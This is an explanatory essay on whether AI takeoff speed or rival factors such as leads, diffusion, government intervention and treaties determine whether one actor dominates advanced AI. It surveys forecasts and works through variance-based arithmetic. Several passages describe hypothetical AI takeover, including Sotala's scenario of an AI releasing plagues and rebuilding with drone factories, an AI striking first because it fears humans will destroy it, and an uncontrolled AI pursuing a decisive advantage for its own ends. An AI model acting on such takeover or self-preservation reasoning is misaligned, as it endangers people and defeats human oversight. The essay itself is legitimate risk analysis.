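# Takeoff speed and the other factors that decide whether one actor dominates advanced AI

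## Background: one dominant actor, takeoff speed and decisive advantage

Takeoff speed is how quickly artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Since at least 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the point online, people who try to foresee the effects of advanced AI have linked this speed to whether power will end up with one actor or stay divided among several. The usual argument is that if AI improves very fast, the first developer gets too far ahead to catch before anyone can respond, and if it improves slowly, rivals keep up. Other writers think speed matters less than the size of the first developer's lead, what governments do, how rivals react, or whether the leader wants to dominate.

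### One actor or several

In a unipolar outcome, a single actor holds more power than all the others could jointly resist. In a multipolar outcome, two or more actors keep enough power that none can impose its will on the rest. The single actor could be a firm, a state, a coalition, a joint authority that states set up by treaty, or an AI system that its developers no longer control.

It isn't always clear what counts as "one actor". Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues that a coalition which pools its AI research is just another project, and so could come to dominate. He then wonders whether the entire world economy would count too, but partly withdraws the idea, because almost everyone takes part in the economy while only a few people would control even a broad AI coalition. That distinction seems sensible, so a group counts as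 one actor if its members make decisions together, but not if they only trade with each other.

The kind of actor a forecast is about also matters. In a later post, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, the best-known defender of gradual progress, as agreeing that a major world power might pull ahead technologically and easily win a war. Christiano doubted this only for smaller entities such as companies. Kokotajlo replied that small entities often gain control of large ones, and he had in mind a company taking over the US government through lobbying and activism rather than war.

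### Having an advantage, using it, and agreeing to one authority

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition of a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) as technological and other advantages large enough for "complete world domination". Whether an advantage is decisive depends on the circumstances. According to the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction, since the dominant actor may need to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones. A machine that could destroy civilisation only by destroying itself too would not have a DSA.

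An actor with a decisive advantage may be too cautious or too ethical to use it, or may try and fail through bad luck. Kokotajlo thought that a human project with a well-behaved AI might help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised projects instead of taking over the world.

A single top authority can also emerge without anyone first having a DSA. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine. Bostrom describes two ways a singleton could form. An agency with a decisive technological lead could stop others from catching up, or support for a common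 authority could grow, perhaps after a catastrophe, much as the League of Nations and the United Nations grew out of the world wars. He also thinks a singleton could consist of a self-enforcing moral code that everyone has reason to adopt. No particular actor would hold power in that case, so the outcome would be a singleton but not unipolar. Conversely, if an actor has a DSA but leaves everyone else alone, power is unipolar for as long as the advantage lasts, but no single authority governs.

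The two routes to a single dominant actor need separate treatment because takeoff speed may affect them in opposite ways. A fast takeoff could give one project a lead, whereas governments need time to negotiate a common authority.

### What takeoff speed measures

Takeoff speed is different from timelines, which are forecasts of when advanced AI arrives. Human-level AI could arrive next year and take twenty years to far surpass people, or arrive in fifty years and far surpass them within a week. The essay *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* recommends that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-like breadth, arrive early and take off slowly. It acknowledges that a slow, continuous takeoff probably means more actors and wider spread of powerful models.

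Discontinuity is a separate matter. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, a 2021 post from a project that modelled disagreements about AI risk, defines a discontinuity as a very large and sudden gain compared with what the earlier trend would imply. It distinguishes this from an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that makes better AI. Either can happen without the other. For instance, adding one missing component could make a whole system work, causing a jump without the feedback loop. Smooth progress can still be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. In Tom Davidson's forecast, which the post reviews, AI goes from 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, with no break in the curve, and becomes significantly superhuman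 within another year.

Writers also disagree about how to measure takeoff speed. Bostrom measures the time from human-level AI to an intellect far beyond that of all humanity combined. He calls a takeoff slow if this takes decades or centuries and fast if it takes minutes to days. Christiano uses economic growth, and calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. A takeoff spread over several years can therefore be slow by Christiano's definition but between slow and fast by Bostrom's.

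Yudkowsky criticises the economic test. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of his comments on Christiano's essay and of their debate, he says he mainly expects growth to stay around 5% a year until a superintelligent system kills everyone. He argues that regulation and slow adoption would keep earlier systems from raising output much. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, for example, achieves little when other steps cause the delay. On this view, growth figures would not reveal the change until it was too late. The 2021 modelling post partly agrees, noting that slow politics and regulation might stretch out economic doublings even while AI itself accelerates.

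A third measure is the pace of AI research. If AI takes over AI research before most other work, the research loop will already be well under way when AI can do 20% of the economy's tasks. For the same events, measuring from that point therefore gives a shorter takeoff than measuring from when AI can do 20% of research tasks. For judging dominance, the pace at the frontier is probably the most useful of the three measures, because that is where a leader pulls away or fails to. Economic growth indicates how much strong AI the rest of the world is already using when the leader moves.

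Some definitions of takeoff speed include the number of actors, which settles the question of dominance in advance. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) opens by contrasting a breakthrough within a small group, which it labels "fast takeoff", with a continuous and distributed acceleration. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (Barnett, 2020) sorts the various usages and lists whether the dynamics are local or global, and whether the effect is monopolistic, alongside the length and shape of the curve. If "fast" means "in one place", the claim that a fast takeoff produces a single winner is nearly true by definition, and no evidence could count against it. The claim is worth testing only if "fast" refers to pace alone.

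### Lead in time and lead in capability

A leader can be ahead in two senses. The clock-time lead is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current level. The capability gap is how much better the leader's systems are at a given moment. Kokotajlo's review illustrates the difference with two identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp, the second entering three seconds after the first. The distance between them grows the whole way, but the first car is still three seconds ahead when they reach the motorway. The distance represents the capability gap, and the seconds represent the clock-time lead. Faster progress can widen the gap without lengthening the lead, so a statement that "the leader is pulling away" is incomplete unless it is clear which of the two it refers to.

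### How the dispute developed

Bostrom's 2014 book linked takeoff speed to whether one actor or several would dominate, arguing that the shorter the takeoff, the less likely two projects are to go through it at the same time. For some years, discussion of a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) mostly assumed a hard takeoff, in which an AI becomes vastly superior to humans within a relatively short time.

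In 2016 Kaj Sotala argued in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* that a hard takeoff is sufficient but not necessary for quickly gaining a decisive strategic advantage. He preferred to ask which competencies an AI must master, and at what level relative to humans. The deciding factor is whether some offensive capability exceeds humanity's defences. A hard takeoff makes this a safe assumption, because the AI is then better than humans at everything, but a modest edge in one critical field might be enough if attack is easier than defence. His example is an AI that is strong in biological warfare and only moderately good at logistics and production. It releases plagues, then rebuilds with legally bought drone factories.

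Several things besides intelligence set the threshold in Sotala's account. An AI that depends on power stations run by people would lose its power supply if it destroyed them, so it needs the means to rebuild. Attacks that hit only its opponents harm it less than attacks on an economy it shares with them. A system indifferent to human life can use cruder methods than one that cares about people now living, so the one that cares may need more sophisticated abilities to get its way. A system that believes humans are about to destroy it might attack before it is sure it could rebuild.

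Sotala argues only that this scenario is possible and does not estimate its probability. The scenario also pits one AI against humanity. It leaves out other developers, who in a gradual takeoff would presumably have AI that is nearly as capable, some of it working on defence. Sotala does show that the balance between attack and defence can decide the outcome at a given takeoff speed.

Christiano argued in his 2018 essay that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that already brings almost as much growth and military capability. The best system would then have many close competitors. Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that a precursor with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the impact. Chimpanzees, for example, share most of the human brain's design but have far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. Christiano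 thinks this comparison is misleading because evolution was not trying to make chimpanzees useful, whereas AI developers will be trying to make AI useful. Even so, he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

In a 2019 essay, Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's picture of a soft takeoff, which he had heard Christiano sum up as the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Many people concluded from this picture that no one would gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), because growth would be spread over many projects that would trade technology, steal it from each other and form coalitions against any front-runner. Kokotajlo disagreed. He put the chance that a single project or AI would be able to gain a DSA at 30% or more, since a shorter lead should give the same superiority when progress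 is faster. In his review of the essay, he withdrew this argument because he found that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in clock time. He still thought a DSA was possible in a soft takeoff, but now saw a strong automatic force against it wherever progress is widely distributed.

### Speed and dominance in different combinations

The table below combines two comparisons of these views, one from the 2021 modelling post and the other from *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, Issawiki. Kokotajlo's growth assumption comes from his essay. Eric Drexler, in the last row, expects many specialised AI services instead of one general agent.

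| Writer | Intelligence explosion | Sudden jump | Economic growth | One dominant actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Yes | Yes | Ever faster, with no significant doublings on the way | Yes |
| Christiano | Yes | No | Ever faster, with complete doublings of about a year on the way | No |
| Hanson | Probably not | No | Doubling every few weeks or months | No |
| Kokotajlo (2019) | Yes | No | Industrial Revolution, 10 to 100 times faster | Possible |
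| Drexler | Probably not | No | Not stated | Probably not |

Hanson expects many actors even in an economy that doubles every few weeks or months, which would be unprecedented growth. In a remark that Issawiki quotes, he disputed how fast one AI system would grow relative to the entire rest of the world. Kokotajlo also departs from the usual pairing of fast takeoff with one dominant actor, because he combines gradual progress with possible dominance.

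The table records opinions, so it cannot show what causes what. Some entries are also uncertain. Rice put question marks on several and noted that Kokotajlo's row should be split, because Kokotajlo had more than one scenario in mind. Rice also suspected that a DSA without a discontinuity would be unstable, since an actor who gained one without a large lead in AI could probably create such a lead soon afterwards. If so, a huge capability gap may sometimes result from dominance rather than cause it.

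Speed may also change during a takeoff. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* describes a mixed case in which progress is gradual until AI has slightly less than human general intelligence and abrupt after that. Drexler, quoted on the same page, finds it extremely implausible that humanity will encounter high-level AI without first having AI that could be decisive in the hands of an ingenious and well-resourced group. If so, one actor might become dominant before the abrupt phase begins.

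### The rival factors

The 2021 modelling post treats speed as an indirect influence on how widely AI capability is distributed. Even in an intelligence explosion, all projects might accelerate together and none pull ahead. A faster takeoff still favours concentration in that model, because cutting-edge AI would speed up more than the rest of society and laggards would find it harder to catch up. Other influences in the model, such as high fixed costs that keep competitors out, owe little to speed. Across the wider literature the main candidates are these:

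- The head start that the leading developer has when takeoff begins, in time and in capability.
- Power conversion, the step from better AI to economic, military or political power. Sotala's balance of attack and defence belongs here.
- Diffusion, the spread of the leader's advances by publication, trade, imitation, hiring or theft. A thief who copies the model weights, the file of learned numbers that is the trained system, can run that system given enough chips.
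- Government intervention. A state may fund the leading developer, restrain it or take it over.
- Mergers between developers, including those under a merge-and-assist clause, a developer's promise to stop competing with, and to help, a rival that is close to building highly capable AI.
- International agreement, which could create a joint authority or merely slow the race. Kokotajlo and his co-authors take the second line in "AI 2040", a policy roadmap discussed on a Lawfare podcast, in which the United States and China become highly transparent about their AI research.
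- Resistance by rivals, through counterbalancing (joining forces or arming against the strongest) or preventive sabotage of the leader's project.
- Alignment cost, the time, money or performance that a developer gives up to make its AI reliably do what is intended. A careful leader may spend its lead on this, and a careless one may lose control, in which case the AI itself could become the dominant actor.
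- The leader's own decision whether to use a decisive advantage once it has one.

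## What it would mean for one factor to mainly determine the outcome

The claim that takeoff speed, or any of the rival factors just listed, "mainly" decides whether one actor dominates could mean three different things. It could mean that knowing the factor would reduce uncertainty about the outcome the most, that changing it would affect the outcome the most, or that dominance is impossible without it. A factor can mainly decide the outcome in one of these senses but not the others, so two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about whether speed is decisive.

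If dominance requires a fast takeoff, and a fast takeoff is almost certain, then news of one would hardly change a forecast of dominance, but preventing it would rule dominance out. Conversely, a forecaster might learn a lot about who will end up dominant from a jump in one developer's share price, but a government ban on trading the shares would probably not change the result.

Writers often treat these questions as one. *Poll* (Kokotajlo and Nabeshima, 2021) asked readers of the forum LessWrong which variables matter most for "predicting and influencing" how AI goes, which combines two questions, but it listed takeoff speed separately from whether one organisation or many will control transformative AI. *What are the top priorities in a slow-takeoff, multipolar world* was written by someone who had worked for years with a model of "fast-takeoff and therefore a unipolar world", which treats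 speed and control as a single variable.

### The race as a chain of conditions

The usual argument from speed to dominance describes a race, and the winner of the race dominates only if several things happen in turn:

1. One actor has a lead over its rivals.
2. Takeoff turns the lead into a large capability gap.
3. The gap survives copying, theft, government intervention and the resistance of rivals.
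4. The leader converts its better AI into economic, military or political power.
5. The leader uses that power.

The last condition matters only if "dominance" means actual control, because unused power is enough for a unipolar outcome.

Arguments for a decisive lead often emphasise the earlier conditions. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of only months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion, because those months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. That covers the first two conditions, but the wider doctrine also requires advanced AI to yield new weapons and the leader to be able to keep its advantage indefinitely once it passes some point. Aschenbrenner expects the military advantage to hold even against nuclear deterrents, but someone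 could accept his view of the pace of research and still reject that claim.

The probability of the whole chain is the probability of a lead, times the probability that takeoff widens it given that there is a lead, and so on. If five conditions each have an 80% chance given the ones before, the chance of dominance is only 33%. Takeoff speed most directly affects the second condition, but it also affects the third, because a faster takeoff leaves rivals and governments less time to act. Its effect on the fourth is less clear, because factories and weapons take time to build, so AI research might advance much faster than the power it is supposed to produce. Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, models the economic side of this fourth condition.

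One actor could also come to dominate without winning a race. States could set up a joint authority by treaty, the leading developers could merge, or a government could gather most of the world's research effort into one project from the start. A merged developer would still have to hold off anyone who stayed outside, so some of the later links would still apply, but no one would have to pull ahead during takeoff. A fast takeoff can therefore be necessary for winning a race but not for dominance.

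### Share of variance and interaction

Share of variance makes the forecasting question exact. If an event has probability p, its variance is p(1 − p), which is greatest when p is 0.5 and zero when the outcome is certain. A factor's share is the fraction of that variance that would disappear, on average, if a forecaster learned only that factor's value. Statisticians call this the first-order Sobol index or main effect, and *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) describes it along with related measures. The variance left after adding up the separate shares is interaction, meaning uncertainty that goes away only when the forecaster learns two or more factors together.

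In an invented case, one actor dominates if takeoff is fast and governments don't intervene, and no one dominates otherwise. Each condition has a probability of 0.5, and the two are independent. The chance of dominance is therefore 0.25. If dominance counts as 1 and no dominance as 0, the variance of the outcome is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875.

If the forecaster learns that takeoff is slow, dominance is impossible and the variance drops to zero. If the forecaster learns that it is fast, the chance of dominance rises to 0.5 and the variance to 0.25, so the forecaster is less certain than before. The variance averages 0.125 over the two cases, so learning the speed removes 0.0625 on average, a third of the original variance. By the same arithmetic, learning whether governments intervene removes a third. The last third is interaction, because the effect of each factor depends on the other.

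We can add a treaty that creates a single authority with probability 0.2, whatever happens in the race. One actor then dominates if the treaty succeeds or if both race conditions hold. The treaty contributes 0.2 to the chance of dominance, and the race, which produces dominance a quarter of the time, contributes another 0.2 from the 80% of cases without a treaty. The total chance is 0.4, and the variance is 0.24.

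With a treaty, dominance is certain, so the variance is zero. Without one, which happens 80% of the time, the chance of dominance is 0.25 and the variance is 0.1875. The average variance is therefore 0.15, so learning whether there is a treaty removes 0.09 of the total variance of 0.24, or 37.5%. Learning the takeoff speed changes the chance of dominance to either 0.6 or 0.2, with variances of 0.24 and 0.16. These average 0.20, so learning the speed removes 0.04, or 16.7%.

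| Factor | Chance of dominance if it is present | Chance if it is absent | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 60% | 20% | 16.7% |
| No intervention | 60% | 20% | 16.7% |
| Treaty | 100% | 25% | 37.5% |
| Interaction | – | – | 29.2% |

The treaty explains the most, but someone who wants to prevent dominance would do better to target takeoff speed. Ruling out the treaty lowers the chance of dominance from 40% to 25%, while guaranteeing a slow takeoff lowers it to 20%. Someone who wants a single authority would do better to secure the treaty, which raises the chance to 100%, than a fast takeoff, which raises it only to 60%. None of the three factors is necessary for dominance any more.

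Even the answer to the forecasting question depends on which index is used. Speed explains 17% of the variance on its own, but statisticians also use a total index, which *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) describes as the part of the variance that a factor explains together with all its interactions. Here the total index is about 42% for speed, 42% for intervention and 50% for the treaty. These figures add up to more than 100% because each interaction counts towards every factor involved in it.

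The shares also depend heavily on the starting probabilities. If a fast takeoff is 95% likely in the version without a treaty, its share falls from 33% to under 5% and intervention's share rises to about 90%, though a fast takeoff is just as necessary as before. In general, when several independent conditions are all necessary, the least likely one explains the most on its own. If dominance depends only on five such conditions, each 80% likely, then each explains only about 12% on its own and interaction explains the remaining 39%. None of the five would be the main factor, even though the absence of any one would prevent dominance.

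Two forecasters with different probabilities can therefore both be right about what explains most of their own uncertainty. The Forecasting Research Institute found something similar for AI risk in general in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which compared people concerned about AI catastrophe with sceptics. The most informative questions for the concerned group were about alignment, while for the sceptics they were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking by AI. The same could easily be true of dominance, since someone who already takes a fast takeoff for granted will find other questions more informative.

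### Why correlation spoils the split

The worked example assumed that speed and intervention are independent, which is unrealistic because a fast takeoff gives governments less time to notice what is happening, pass laws or take over a developer.

Setting the treaty aside, suppose that governments stay out of 80% of fast takeoffs and only 20% of slow ones, while the overall probability of each condition remains 0.5. The chance of dominance is now 40% instead of 25%. Learning the speed alone removes two thirds of the variance. Learning about intervention alone also removes two thirds, because governments staying out is strong evidence that takeoff was fast. The two shares add up to 133%, so they can no longer be treated as separate parts of the total variance. *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis* warns of this result for dependent inputs.

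One remedy, from game theory, is to divide the joint contribution of a group of factors among its members, a method studied in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss, 2017). *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) illustrates it with three independent factors, each of which keeps its own share and gets an equal part of the interactions it belongs to. The resulting shares are never negative and always sum to 100%, even when the factors are correlated.

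But Shapley effects don't show what matters in this dispute, which is whether speed and intervention interact or depend on each other. They give each factor 50% in the correlated example and also in the original example, where the two were independent. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* lists this inability to tell interaction from dependence as a limitation of the method.

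A better way to divide the credit is to ask which factor affects the other. If speed affects intervention but not the reverse, then speed should get credit for the cases in which a fast takeoff leaves governments no time to act. Speed would then account for two thirds of the variance, and intervention for the third that remains once the speed is known. But intervention may also affect speed, since a government that restrains a developer could slow the takeoff. In that case, the statistics alone aren't enough to divide the variance between them.

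Sometimes two factors are correlated because they share a cause. *My AI Opinions*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a 40% chance that the United States and China agree on a well-designed pause before AI becomes unstoppable. It puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% without considering a pause. Multiplying by the 60% chance of no pause would lower the risk to 12%, but the post leaves it at 20%, partly because longer timelines and more warning shots (frightening accidents or near-accidents) make both a pause and successful alignment more likely. A pause would therefore tend to happen in worlds that were already safer. A forecast of dominance that accounts for a treaty restraining a race would face the same problem, since the conditions that make the treaty more likely may also affect the chance of dominance.

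Correlation can also make speed look unimportant when it isn't. Suppose the treaty succeeds in 40% of slow takeoffs and never in fast ones, which keeps its overall chance at 20%, and governments again stay out half the time at either speed. One actor then dominates in 50% of fast takeoffs, always by winning the race, and in 40% of slow ones, always through the treaty. Speed explains only about 1% of the variance in whether anyone dominates, but it completely determines which kind of actor does.

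Forecasters don't agree on the correlations, either. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), those who expect a gradual takeoff generally think that AI will transform the economy at about the rate at which it improves, while those who expect a rapid one think the two rates could differ. If AI improves much faster than the economy adopts it, a leader's rivals and regulators would be working with much older AI than the leader has, and takeoff speed would affect several links of the chain at once.

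### The Modeling Transformative AI Risks diagram

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project, whose 2021 post on takeoff the previous section used, tried to diagram all of these dependencies. It built on an earlier diagram of disagreements by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. Its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), presents a map of hypotheses and a first software version of it that accepts probability estimates.

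Each node in the diagram represents a disputed question, and the arrows represent influence. The central event is the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do almost all the economically relevant information-processing that people do. One set of nodes covers whether capability will jump suddenly and whether there will be an intelligence explosion. These nodes influence both "Takeoff Speed", which is the growth rate of the economy once HLMI has matured, and "HLMI is Distributed", which is whether many comparably powerful systems will exist side by side.

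According to *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, fast growth makes it harder for laggards to catch up, and it also encourages secrecy because a developer may gain more from using an innovation to improve its own AI than from selling it. A sudden jump differs because one project presumably reaches it first, even if growth afterwards is modest.

Another post in the series, *Modeling failure modes of high level machine intelligence*, extends the diagram to a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), with three paths leading to it. Several HLMI systems may form a coalition, the first HLMI may gain the advantage before any competitor exists, or one of several HLMIs may overtake the rest. All three depend on whether HLMI is distributed. Speed also has a direct link to the DSA node, because faster growth widens the gap between the leader and other projects and makes those projects more likely to give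 up or be taken over. One would have to follow both links to find speed's full effect.

The team describes a calculation for one path, "economic takeover", in which the leading project attacks no one and grows until it produces more than half of world output. Its success depends on how large it is when it reaches HLMI, how fast it then grows, and whether its lead lasts long enough. A project that starts at a thousandth of the world economy needs about ten doublings if everyone else stands still. A one-year lead is enough if the project doubles every month, but far too short if it doubles every year and so needs ten years. The two factors interact, since the value of the lead depends on the speed of growth. The team treats half of world output as an upper limit on what a DSA requires, because people have taken over countries with much less, as Hitler did by manipulating Germany's political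 system.

The diagram also separates being able to achieve a DSA from choosing to pursue one. A project may pursue one because its AI seeks influence for its own ends, or because the people in charge direct an obedient AI to do so.

Two features would limit how well the diagram could identify the main factor, even with a number at every node. First, a single node called "governing systems" covers governments, laws and norms, and can include rival AI projects too, so it can't separate government intervention from resistance by competitors. Second, the team says that the arrows represent probabilistic influence and that the model isn't strictly causal. For example, short timelines raise the model's probability that few breakthroughs remain, but they don't cause few to remain. The diagram is therefore suited to forecasting, but it can't reliably show what would happen if someone deliberately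 slowed AI down.

### Forecasts of dominance at different speeds

A survey could measure the share of the variance due to speed alone with only three numbers from each respondent: the probability p of a fast takeoff, the chance a of one dominant actor if takeoff is fast, and the chance b if it is slow. The overall chance of dominance is then q = pa + (1 − p)b, and speed's share of the variance is p(1 − p)(a − b)² divided by q(1 − q). None of the surveys and forecasts found for this report includes both a and b, so they can't be used to calculate this share.

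The nearest survey, *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022), collected 79 sets of likelihood ratings from AI researchers, risk analysts and members of online forums. On average, respondents rated a multipolar spread of advanced AI at 66%, a decentralised one at 49% and a centralised one at 38%. They rated a fast takeoff at 45%. The three ratings for spread add up to 153%, so they can't be the probabilities of exclusive alternatives. Respondents were also told to judge each condition independently of the others.

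Even if 45% for a fast takeoff and 38% for centralisation are read as probabilities, speed's share could be anywhere from zero to about 75%. It is zero if centralisation is equally likely at either speed, and about 75% if centralisation happens only after a fast takeoff. The correlations between ratings that Kilian and colleagues report don't determine the share either, because they show which ratings tend to move together, not how likely centralisation is after a fast takeoff. Their definition of the takeoff categories also includes how far power shifts, which is part of the outcome that speed is supposed to explain.

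Forecasters on prediction sites have given very different answers when asked directly about dominance. On Metaculus' *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023), 59 forecasters gave a 33% chance in November 2025. The forecast was 50% in October 2024, with a spread from 17% to 74%. Under the rule Jacob Pfau quotes, the question resolves yes if the most powerful AI system accounts for more than half of world output within five years of the first transformative AI, which must itself raise growth to 20–30% a year. The forecast therefore assumes very fast growth, and there is no matching figure for slower growth.

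The play-money market *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period* stood at 64%, but it is only about whether the first superintelligence will become more powerful than any single government before a second one appears. That is a much weaker condition than being able to overpower everyone else together. Few people seem to have traded on the market.

In July 2025, 58 forecasters on Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will a single AI company dominate the world* (2024) gave a probability of 3%. This question differs from the one that got 33% because it starts from AGI instead of an acceleration of growth, and because it asks about a company instead of an AI system. The second difference could account for the whole gap, so the two figures don't show that fast growth makes dominance about ten times as likely.

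## The argument that a fast takeoff decides

The best-known case for treating speed as decisive is an argument about timing in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*. Bostrom presents it as a first rough analysis and refines it later in the chapter. It has four premises:

1. The leading project is some time ahead of the next one.
2. If takeoff takes less time than this lag, the leader finishes before the follower begins.
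3. A leader that has finished alone can stop the others.
4. It has reason to do so.

For the first premise, Bostrom looks at six technologies that the superpowers raced to build. The second country followed the first by very roughly 49 months for the fission bomb, 36 for the fusion bomb, 4 for satellites, 1 for human spaceflight, 4 for intercontinental missiles and 60 for missiles with several warheads. Surveillance and globalisation may shorten such lags, but he doubts they will disappear. Some projects will have better staff or ideas, and a rival that can watch the leader closely may still need many months to switch to its approach. If completion times are normally distributed, adding competitors shrinks the expected gap between first and second only very slowly, and there are rarely more than a handful of serious contenders anyway.

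The second premise compares the length of the takeoff with these lags. A takeoff of hours, days or weeks is shorter than nearly all of them, so two projects would almost certainly not go through it at the same time. A takeoff of many years or decades is longer than the lags, so several projects probably would. *The polarity problem*, a draft essay, makes a similar comparison but uses the time the first power-seeking AI takes to gain power, which could be much longer than the time it takes to become intelligent.

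Takeoffs that last about a year are the hard case. Bostrom shows that one project can still finish far ahead of another when their takeoffs overlap. Suppose takeoff lasts twelve months and the leader is six months ahead. A system takes nine months to go from human level to the crossover, the point at which it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader then finishes three months before the follower reaches the crossover. So the lead only has to be longer than the explosive last phase, not the whole takeoff.

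He says less in this chapter about how the winner would stop the others. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a Forethought research note that reaches a similar conclusion, suggests that the project might automate almost the whole economy, build an army very rapidly, disarm other powers without bloodshed, or sabotage their AI work, but it calls this speculative. It argues that the outcome depends on speed, on how long the rapid progress lasts, and on how far the project can manage without outside suppliers. A private company is the least likely winner, according to the note, because the company's own government starts with far more force and can step in.

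On the fourth premise, Bostrom accepts that people often hold back because they dislike gambling with what they have, they fear that fellow conspirators will turn on them, and conquest takes a lot of resources. But an AI might have none of these inhibitions, and with a big enough technological lead, conquest would take far fewer resources. A country that could safely disarm all others at the press of a button, without hurting anyone, would find a first strike much more tempting than the United States did in 1945.

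### How large a gap a fixed lead produces

Simple arithmetic shows why speed matters so much in this argument. Call the clock-time lead L and the time in which capability doubles d. The follower is now where the leader was a time L ago, and the leader has doubled its capability L/d times since then. The leader's system is therefore 2^(L/d) times as capable. With a lead of three months, the gap is as follows:

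| Doubling time | Doublings in three months | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.25 | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 1 | 2 times |
| 1 month | 3 | 8 times |
| 1 week | 13 | about 8,000 times |

This assumes that the lead stays at three months however fast progress becomes. If faster progress also shortens the lead, the gap grows less, or not at all. The gap depends only on the ratio of the lead to the doubling time, so halving the doubling time has the same effect as doubling the lead.

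In an intelligence explosion, the doubling time would keep falling. Bostrom describes a case where capability doubles every 18 months until the crossover. After that, the system's own work adds to a constant outside effort, and he assumes that further improvement keeps getting easier. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and within 18 months of the crossover the system is a thousand times as capable.

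If a follower is on the same curve three months behind, the leader is only 12% ahead at the crossover. Fifteen months later the leader is about twice as capable as the follower, and when it reaches the thousandfold mark it is more than a hundred times as capable. Bostrom offers the curve only as an illustration, and it can't be literally true, since capability becomes infinite 18 months after the crossover.

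### Compounding differences and Christiano's reply

Thomas Larsen, an AI forecaster, thinks that even a gradual approach ends with one actor ahead. He distinguishes three cases. In the first, AI does little of importance until it takes over AI research, and then it improves explosively. In the second, AI changes the economy a great deal before that explosion. In the third, there is no explosion, perhaps because computing power runs short. Larsen expects several actors to last mainly in the third case. He argues that small differences in research ability compound in a continuous takeoff. He also finds the third case unlikely, because running an AI takes little computing power compared with training it. A developer could run very many copies as researchers, and they would probably find easy improvements that people had missed.

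Whether a lead compounds depends on its source. If the leader is consistently 10% faster at research, its capability after a year is about 7% higher than its rival's when capability doubles every twelve months, and more than twice as high when it doubles every month. But if two developers have equal staff and chips and one started earlier, as in Bostrom's example, they follow the same curve. The ratio between their capabilities then widens only while the growth rate is rising. It stays the same under steady exponential growth and shrinks if the growth rate is falling. Larsen's argument is therefore strongest if AI research feeds back on itself enough to keep the growth rate rising, or if one developer has a lasting edge that others can't copy.

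Christiano replied to Bostrom's chapter soon after the book came out, and Grace (2014) includes his reply in *Superintelligence 7*, a guide to the chapter for an online reading group. He wrote that new technologies usually spread through the whole world or, in wartime, stay within one country or coalition. He argued that a small group with better technology still does research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless its advantage outweighs its small size. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely.

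If capability in the table means productivity, a three-month lead produces a 10,000-fold gap only if productivity doubles in just under a week. Larger developers need a smaller gap. One that spent $100 billion a year would need a hundredfold rise to reach the same size, which a three-month lead provides if the doubling time is about two weeks.

One reader objected that a project needn't outproduce the whole economy if it can overpower the world's armies or steal what others make. Christiano replied that even a 1,000-fold rise would leave the project smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought AI was better suited to production than to war, so a dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to seize those of others. He made an exception for the case where AI research went abruptly from a minor activity to the most valuable thing in the world, because a company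 with 0.01% of the world's resources could then suddenly have 90%.

Grace adds a different objection, that AI could outperform all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage. This would happen if the developer sold it widely and the copies worked for different owners.

Christiano's 2018 essay describes many close competitors, which suggests a further reply. The runners-up have systems nearly as good as the leader's and can use them to resist. Christiano doesn't spell this out in the passages cited here, but Issa Rice reconstructs his view this way on Issawiki. Rice guesses that the runners-up would fight back "somewhat effectively" and soon reach the level from which the leader had attacked, though the leader would have moved further ahead by then.

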